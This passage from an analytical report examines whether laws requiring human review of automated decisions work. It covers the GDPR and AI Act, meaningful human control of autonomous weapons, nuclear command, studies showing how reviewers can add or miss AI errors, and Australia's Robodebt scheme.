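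Utah is letting an AI system qualify to prescribe acne treatment in stages. In the state's pilot with Nolla Health, physicians approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026).

Illinois law requires a human however well the machine performs, whereas in Utah the human's role shrinks as evidence accumulates. Utah's requirement seems to rest on uncertainty about the app, which a record of agreement with physicians is meant to reduce. But agreement is an imperfect measure, because it would count against an app that was right when the physicians were wrong and would pass an app that copied their mistakes.

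An insurer that wrongly refuses cancer treatment can also do far more harm than an app that picks the wrong acne treatment, so success in Utah would be a poor argument for repealing the laws in California and Arizona.

### Waivers and penalties

The laws also differ in who can waive the requirement for a human and in how much a breach can cost a large organisation. Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the maximum.

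| Law | Who can waive the requirement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected, by explicit consent, or a legislature that provides safeguards | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The person affected, usually just by not asking for a human | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody, except that EU or national law can drop the two-person check in some fields | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
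| California, Senate Bill 1120 | Nobody | Fines, and criminal liability for a health plan's wilful breach |
| Illinois therapy act | Nobody | $10,000 per violation |

The largest GDPR fines may not worry a benefits office, because EU countries can decide whether their public authorities pay them at all, and any fine on a public body comes out of public money. A claimant may care more that a court can declare the refusal of her benefit unlawful.

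### What each law is trying to protect

The GDPR restricts automated decisions mainly according to how much they matter to the person. It therefore covers the weekly benefit calculation, which takes no judgement but matters a great deal to claimants. The French law applied to judgements of behaviour and not to the calculation. A legislator who mainly fears that officials will use computers to avoid responsibility has good reason to prefer the French rule, while one who mainly fears serious harm has reason to prefer the GDPR's.

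In SCHUFA, the CJEU said Article 22 aims to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, and mentioned discrimination and the need to minimise errors. Article 14 also aims to reduce risk. Whether requiring a human serves these aims depends on facts that can change. If a system became fairer and more accurate than the officials it replaced, requiring a human would reduce risk only if that human caught more errors than they introduced.

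Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect individual dignity. He proposes that the law protect people's ability to act for themselves, through mechanisms that don't depend only on humans in the loop. The European rules already contain some, such as the rights to learn how a system works and to contest its result. But someone has to rule on the challenge. If a machine hears it too, a claimant who believes the office's software is biased may have to take that complaint to more software, so the case for a human seems stronger for appeals than for first decisions. (Whether people have a moral right to a human decision is a separate question.)

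All of these laws also focus on decisions about particular people, so they don't cover most of functions 5 and 6. Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals, and probably not to general eligibility rules. The AI Act lists systems that assess whether someone qualifies for a benefit as high-risk, but not systems that draft the conditions for qualifying. A claimant in the EU could therefore be entitled to have a person review her refusal even though software wrote the rule that led to it and to thousands of other refusals.

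## Human control over the use of force

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so its oversight rules do not cover weapons. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), following UN guidance, describes these as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether such weapons need "meaningful human control", which means that people control what a weapon does in substance and not only in form.

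### How the phrase caught on

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise meant little until the government defined control, and it called for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

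In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for Article 36, Roff and Moyes (2016) base their reasoning on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any real sense. The second premise rules out the kind of automatic approval that the US Supreme Court tolerated in the case about phone subsidies. Roff and Moyes thought control requires predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

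Many delegations were using the phrase "meaningful human control" by 2014, when governments first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, attributes much of the phrase's popularity to its vagueness. A government could endorse it without giving up any weapon it planned to build, and no government wanted to argue that human control need not be meaningful.

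Governments that call for human control over the use of force can mean very different things. On a strict reading, a person must approve each attack. On a looser reading, a person can instead choose the type of target, the area and the duration, as long as they can call the weapon off. On the loosest reading, it is enough that people use judgement in designing, testing and deploying the weapon, which almost any weapon would satisfy. In 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would not have applied to a weapon with a working off switch.

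In 2019 the governments in the Geneva talks agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Like a non-delegable duty in negligence law, this principle determines who is responsible for the result, but not how much of the work a person must do.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to people and machines working together, and proposed two conditions:

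1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

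Some warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under three seconds, so a sailor who had to judge each target at that point would usually be too late.

The ship's captain wants the gun to destroy missiles and spare everything else. If it fires at anything small and fast that is heading for the ship, it responds to the first reason, but whether it responds to the second depends on where the ship is. On the open ocean, with no friendly aircraft nearby, almost nothing except a missile fits that description. Near an airport or among allied jets, something else might. The captain could therefore lose meaningful control by sailing to a busier place, without any change to the software.

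A similar failure killed two British airmen in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down their Tornado jet as it returned from Iraq. The system had classified the descending jet as a missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The system failed the tracking condition because it responded to the jet's flight path rather than to whether the jet was friendly, and the crew's approval did not correct the error.

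To satisfy the tracing condition, the navy needs one person who knows enough about the gun and accepts that they may have to answer for it. An engineer at the manufacturer may know which aircraft the gun could mistake for missiles but not where the ship is, while the captain knows where the ship is but may not know that the gun makes such mistakes. In that case, neither satisfies the condition. The navy could solve this by training the captain properly.

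If meaningful human control requires a weapon to respond to the relevant human reasons, a gun can be under such control without anyone approving individual shots, and a crew's approval of every shot may not be enough to establish it. This standard is more useful than counting the people in the loop, but it needs a separate account of which reasons are relevant, because a weapon that responded perfectly to a murderous commander would be no improvement.

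It is also a weak basis for a stopping point, because it doesn't reserve any function for people. The benefits office would satisfy both conditions if its software responded to the right reasons when hearing appeals, and its director understood the software and answered for it. Tracking will probably become easier as machines improve. Tracing may become harder, because a person will struggle to understand a system that weighs thousands of considerations at once.

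### The American directive and the Red Cross proposal

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is judgement rather than the control that Article 36 asked for. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to send a weapon into a particular area, even if the weapon later picks the target. In 2018 the United States told the Geneva talks that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement varies between weapons and computers perform some functions better than people do.

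The directive relies mainly on procedure and doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. A ship's defensive gun is exempt from this review if an operator supervises it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

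The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed firmer rules in 2021. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as the use of autonomous weapons against people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only within limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of force. They would have to keep these weapons away from civilians, supervise them and be able to switch them off.

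Under the ICRC's proposed rules, a navy could probably keep its anti-missile gun, but no army could use a drone that hunts soldiers on its own, however accurate it was. The ban on unpredictable weapons will cover fewer weapons as engineers make them more predictable. The ban on targeting people doesn't depend on the state of the technology, so it is a better candidate for a lasting limit. Surprisingly, though, it would allow an autonomous weapon to target a tank and kill the crew inside, but not to target the same crew once they had climbed out. The ICRC therefore needs to explain why it matters whether a machine selects a person as its target, apart from whether people die.

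### Keeping humans in nuclear decisions

Nuclear powers have made some of the clearest promises to keep humans involved. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

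In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" over the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry communications about them. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against.

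The three Western governments could consistently oppose the resolution and still insist that a person decide whether to launch, because the resolution concerned entire command systems and assumed the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. But their own promise gives them more freedom than the resolution would to decide what human control requires.

The 2022 promise covers informing a decision as well as carrying it out, and both parts matter equally. Suppose a president has six minutes to respond, and the only evidence of an attack is an AI system's assessment that missiles are on their way. The president has the formal authority to wait, but the system has shaped the choice almost completely. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false. He had reasons to doubt the warning, including that a real attack would probably involve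 far more missiles, while a president who sees only a system's conclusion has less information with which to judge it.

### The vote in New York and the talks in Geneva

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine among those that abstained. A new resolution passed a year later by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained, voted against the new one, as did Israel.

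These large majorities supported fairly mild texts. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked governments to finish working out the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". It stressed "the role of humans in the use of force" but did not mention meaningful human control. It also acknowledged that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

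The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November start negotiations on binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

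The conference ended on 21 November without starting those negotiations. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that governments had avoided the word "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions" (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

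According to Jurist, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary standards. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was also positive but acknowledged that the glass was "half full or half empty" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

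The experts could still produce a treaty, but any government that dislikes their draft can veto it in 2028. Rauf thinks governments that want binding rules might then negotiate elsewhere. They could agree on a strong text much faster there, though the countries most likely to build these weapons might not sign it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, clashed over the same line in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic refused to allow two uses, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons beyond human control.

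Anthropic objected only to fully autonomous weapons, and only under present conditions. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He accepted that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

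The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out was illegal. He objected to a private company dictating the terms on which the armed forces make operational decisions. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs a software company. But a company is normally free to decide what it sells, and a promise to obey the law gives little protection against uses the law does not prohibit.

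On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and moved to cut it off from government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but the lawsuit couldn't settle whether autonomous weapons are acceptable because it concerned whether the government had treated the company lawfully.

The two sides disagreed less about the weapons themselves than the punishment suggests. Neither said that it wanted an AI system to choose human targets unsupervised that year, and neither ruled it out for good. They disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. Anthropic's stated reason for refusing was that the systems were not yet reliable and the safeguards did not yet exist. That was a good reason for caution in 2026, but it can't justify a permanent limit because it would no longer apply once both conditions were met.

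Dispatches says that OpenAI quickly stepped in to do what Anthropic would not. OpenAI, by contrast, said that it shared the objections to both uses. But the wording it published barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement rather than human control, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI's restriction may therefore be much weaker than a flat refusal.

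### Reasons to keep a person in control

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. In his later work he based this on dignity, arguing that when a machine selects a person to kill, it treats them as data points and nobody has considered whether this person should die. That argument would explain why the ICRC distinguishes between a machine that selects a tank and one that selects a soldier.

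Critics reply that soldiers already kill people they know nothing about. An artillery crew may shell a position 20 kilometres away, and the deaths there don't seem more dignified because a human fired the gun. Heyns's supporters can answer that the crew or its commander at least decided to attack those soldiers at that position, whereas someone who releases a drone to hunt for targets may never know whom it attacked. This difference is real, though small for the soldier who dies, and it is greatest when the drone searches a wide area for many hours.

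A second argument is that applying the laws of war takes human judgement. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to spare anyone who is surrendering, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A soldier who sees a man drop his rifle and raise his hands has to judge whether the man is surrendering. Older software could not do this, but current AI models can interpret images and context, so the argument is weaker than it was in 2013. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage is harder to hand over, because better sensors can't determine how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

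A third argument concerns accountability. A war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind, so if a drone kills a family because of an error nobody foresaw, there may be no one to convict (a responsibility gap). The state would still be responsible for what its armed forces did, much as the council in the swimming case could be liable for its contractor. But the risk of personal punishment may deter a commander more than the risk that the government will have to pay compensation. Training commanders and holding them responsible for the weapons they release, as the tracing condition requires, would reduce the problem without banning the weapons.

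### Reasons to let the machine decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure before it fires, and it doesn't seek revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey measured attitudes, not unlawful killings, but it is a reminder that the person controlling a weapon may be frightened and angry.

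If Arkin is right about a particular weapon, requiring a human decision will lead to more civilian deaths, and defenders of that requirement have to justify them. His claim is hard to test. An army can measure on a test range how often a drone mistakes farmers for fighters, but an enemy will study the drone and try to fool it. If every drone runs the same software, an error that one soldier might make once could also occur in a thousand places on the same day.

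Speed is a strong argument for letting the ship's gun fire without human approval, because a person can't approve each shot in time. It is a weaker argument for automating an attack on a building that will still be there tomorrow. But armies have a reason to automate even when there is plenty of time to think. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs its operator's approval can't attack, while one that chooses its own target can.

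### An adversary's lead

The remaining argument for automation is that an enemy will automate anyway. Suppose two rival navies each require an officer to spend 20 seconds checking a target before firing. One cuts this to 10 seconds and gains an advantage, so the other cuts it to five. After a few more rounds, the officers on both sides approve whatever appears on the screen, so they no longer control much, even though both navies still have a human in the loop.

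The limit has moved because it became dangerous to be the only side keeping it. Nobody has shown that the dignity argument is wrong or that machines can weigh civilian lives, and the officers may still believe everything they did at the start.

How far the stopping point moves depends on what each side wants. If each navy would gain by automating whatever the other does, both have a reason to automate, although both might prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to automate won't help unless someone can enforce it. But if each navy would keep its officers in control as long as the other did, the main danger is that one will suspect the other of automating, and reliable information about the other side could be enough to keep officers in control on both. Such information is hard to get. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn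 a supervised drone into an autonomous one, and an observer who sees it strike can't tell whether a person approved the strike.

The argument deserves weight, because a government that loses a war may be unable to protect anyone's dignity. But it can't provide a stopping point, because it supports automating any military decision in which a rival gains by automating first. The waiver for urgent military need in Directive 3000.09 allows the same reasoning, since a rival's new weapon is an obvious example of such a need.

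The pressure to automate is weaker where speed brings little advantage. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so its leader doesn't have to launch within minutes. A rival therefore gains less by automating its own launch decision. This may be why governments have found it easier to promise human control of nuclear weapons than of drones, since a few seconds' delay or a jammed radio can decide a drone battle.

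Governments have also given up weapons before any army had used them widely. In 1995 the parties to the convention now dealing with autonomous weapons agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Blinding lasers offered much less military advantage than autonomous drones do, so the precedent is only mildly encouraging. But some laws of war apply even when obeying them puts an army at a disadvantage and the enemy ignores them. An army must treat its prisoners humanely even if the other side tortures the prisoners it takes. If letting a machine select people to kill is wrong in the same way, the rule against it would still apply when an enemy broke it, though it would be harder to follow.

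## Whether human review improves the decision

Like a navy that has its officers check targets, legislators who require human review mostly assume that the reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test that assumption, and many have. (Some reasons for wanting a human, such as who is entitled to decide, have nothing to do with accuracy and don't depend on the results.)

### What a reviewer has to achieve

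A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes but can also overturn results that were right. Let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of sound results that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first part is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the new ones that the reviewer adds.

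Suppose the benefits office's software decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. An officer reviews them all and corrects 40% of the errors, leaving 300. The officer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 errors. The office now has 585 wrong decisions (5.85%), 85 more than it would have had without the review.

Review lowers the error rate only if w is below ec/(1 − e). The table keeps c at 40% throughout.

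| Machine's error rate | w at which review breaks even | Error rate after review if w is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 5.85% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, human review reduces errors only if the officer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. At a 1% error rate, the threshold rises to 99 times. If accuracy is the only reason for a human check, the check therefore becomes harder to justify as machines improve, unless the reviewers improve too.

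On some tasks, AI may already make almost no errors. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an exercise that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. The exercise asked which state's law applied to an invented car accident, and the experimenters varied which side seemed more sympathetic. The judges departed from the legally correct answer significantly more often than GPT-5, which made no errors, so a reviewer who overturned any of its answers would have introduced a mistake. But this was one narrow question, and the experiment's design determined which answer was correct. Someone who thinks judges should sometimes give way to sympathy would not count every departure as a mistake.

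The formula also counts all errors equally, which an office may not want. A wrong refusal can leave a family without food, while a wrong payment costs the office money. If officers reviewed only refusals, and their own mistakes were to pay people who didn't qualify, the office could reasonably accept a higher total number of errors.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there seems to be enough evidence to step in. A suspicious reviewer steps in on less evidence, which raises both c and w. To raise c alone, the reviewer needs better evidence or more skill at reading it.

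### Helping the person and helping the machine

Legislators started requiring human review well before there was much evidence that it worked. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people could not reliably do what any of the three approaches expected of them. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many face recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and so detained more people. Most of this evidence concerned risk scores and other older tools, so it is a limited guide to current models.

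Later research distinguishes whether AI makes people more accurate from whether people make AI more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported results in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). An office deciding whether to add a human reviewer to a good AI system needs the second comparison.

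The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments with the same design. The AI was 73% accurate in both. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

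Human review cut the AI's error rate on the bird task from 27% to 10%, so the reviewers must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can see that the bird has a red breast can check the AI's answer against that evidence, whereas the people reading hotel reviews had little more than a hunch to go on.

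Better AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

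### Doctors, caseworkers and court staff

A study of skin specialists gives enough detail to fill in the formula. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, so c was about 34%. They reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so w was about 10%. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed a w below 5%.

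That system ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model that a clinic could run on its own computers. With GPT-5, the same system answered 93% of a wider set of questions correctly. At that accuracy, physicians with the same c would have to keep w below about 2.5%.

The closest experiment to the benefits office is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). In Los Angeles, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Those who worked alone got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied. When the chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate, they got 76% right. They could have scored at least 96% by copying all its answers, so most of their remaining mistakes came from rejecting good advice.

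The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. They said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, whatever its quality, and their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 75% to about 30%. They therefore accepted bad advice and rejected good advice in the same sitting. Officials who specialise in one benefit would probably have done better, since these caseworkers deal with a dozen or more programmes and help people apply rather than decide claims.

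Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested AI as a first and as a second opinion on diagnoses in *From Tool to Teammate*. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

Staff may also believe that AI is helping when it isn't. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues report a trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials wrote 788 sets of follow-up questions for claimants and employers, some with an AI tool and some without. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds, and the officials' colleagues, who compared the questions without knowing which had been written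 with AI, saw no clear difference in quality. They also preferred the questions that officials wrote unaided during the trial to those the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. One possible reason is that the trial had no backlog, so the officials had time to think.

Court staff are very short of time in Los Angeles, where the county court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. In a default judgment, the creditor wins because the debtor never replied. Only 6% of debtors reply, so the court's staff are often the only people who check the creditor's evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment outright in 4% of them, for reasons such as an expired time limit, and awarded less money in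 another 10%.

The researchers then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passage in the file that supports its conclusion. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who didn't. These figures don't show whether a reviewer improves on the assistant's own conclusions, but the quoted passages do make those conclusions easier to check. A reviewer may need several minutes to find the date of a debtor's last payment in 55 pages, but only a few seconds to confirm it once the assistant has highlighted it.

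Sources don't always help in this way. When the physicians in Chanda's study thought that a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought that no source supported it, they did so in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, but a plausible explanation is that a quotation from a debtor's file can show when she last paid, but a textbook passage about the right disease may not show which treatment this patient needs.

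### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias accounts for many of the missed errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

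The EU's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of this bias. An experiment in Pakistan gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the answers that some of them received. Patel, a physician who writes a newsletter on medical AI, reports that this group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group whose answers had none. The trial did not include untrained physicians, so the course may have reduced the bias without removing it.

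People can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because, like the caseworkers who rejected good advice, they gave its output too little weight.

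Rare errors are hard to catch even for a reviewer who trusts the AI the right amount. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material. A doctor who reads 70 summaries a day would see about one of these and have to stay alert through the other 69. The same article describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented legal authorities nor the trial court noticed that they were invented. The court relied on them in an order that a higher court later vacated.

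Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than fabrications. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reviewer can check a made-up precedent because it appears on the page, but has nothing to check when the system misses a real one. The reviewer can find the missing precedent only by redoing the research, and an office whose staff redo the research saves little by using the system.

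Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians. Suppose the benefits office does the same, and its software flags 1,000 of its 10,000 claims as uncertain, of which 200 are wrong. An officer who reviews only the flagged claims, with the same c of 40% and w of 3%, corrects 80 errors and adds 24. Total errors fall from 500 to 444, whereas reviewing every claim raised them to 585. But nobody reviews the 300 errors among the unflagged claims, so the plan depends on the software being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

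### The supervisor who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't catch the errors may still be held responsible for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

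One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had a few minutes to make sense of confusing instruments. They made serious mistakes, and more of the public discussion was about those mistakes than about a cockpit design that left the flying to a computer until it became difficult.

The benefits office could create a crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose an officer approves 600 automated refusals a day, at 40 seconds each, and her name appears on every letter. If the software turns out to have misread thousands of bank statements, her managers can point out that she approved the results. She had formal power to reject any refusal, but no time to open the statements and no way of knowing that the same error was appearing in her colleagues' cases.

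Green makes the related complaint that requiring human oversight lets agencies and software companies pass responsibility down to front-line staff, and reassures the public about tools that may not deserve it. This weakens the common argument that a human should be in the loop because somebody must be accountable. Naming a person achieves little if that person could not have prevented the error, and it makes it easier for the people who could have prevented it to avoid being held accountable.

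### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had too little human checking. It used simple automation, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, and that a class action settled for A$1.2 billion. A Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the Prime Minister when its report came out in July 2023.

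The main fault was a method called income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year, so the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lose her job, and correctly report no income while she claims benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging would turn her A$26,000 into A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed.

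Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. According to the New South Wales law journal LSJ, recipients under Robodebt had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes for years long past.

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but a human would have helped only if they had evidence that the machine lacked, as the people looking at birds did. Robodebt had no officer who was required to obtain payslips or bank records before the government demanded money. An officer who saw the same averaged figures and confirmed that the computer had divided by 26 correctly would have approved nearly every false debt.

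Even then, officers would have been correcting the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The scheme also needed someone with the authority to ask whether averaging was lawful, and to stop it if it wasn't. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept averaging for almost three more years.

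Green's proposed remedy targets this second gap. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. An agency that had to defend income averaging in public would have had to explain what happens to people whose earnings vary, a large share of benefit claimants.

### Signs that review has become a formality

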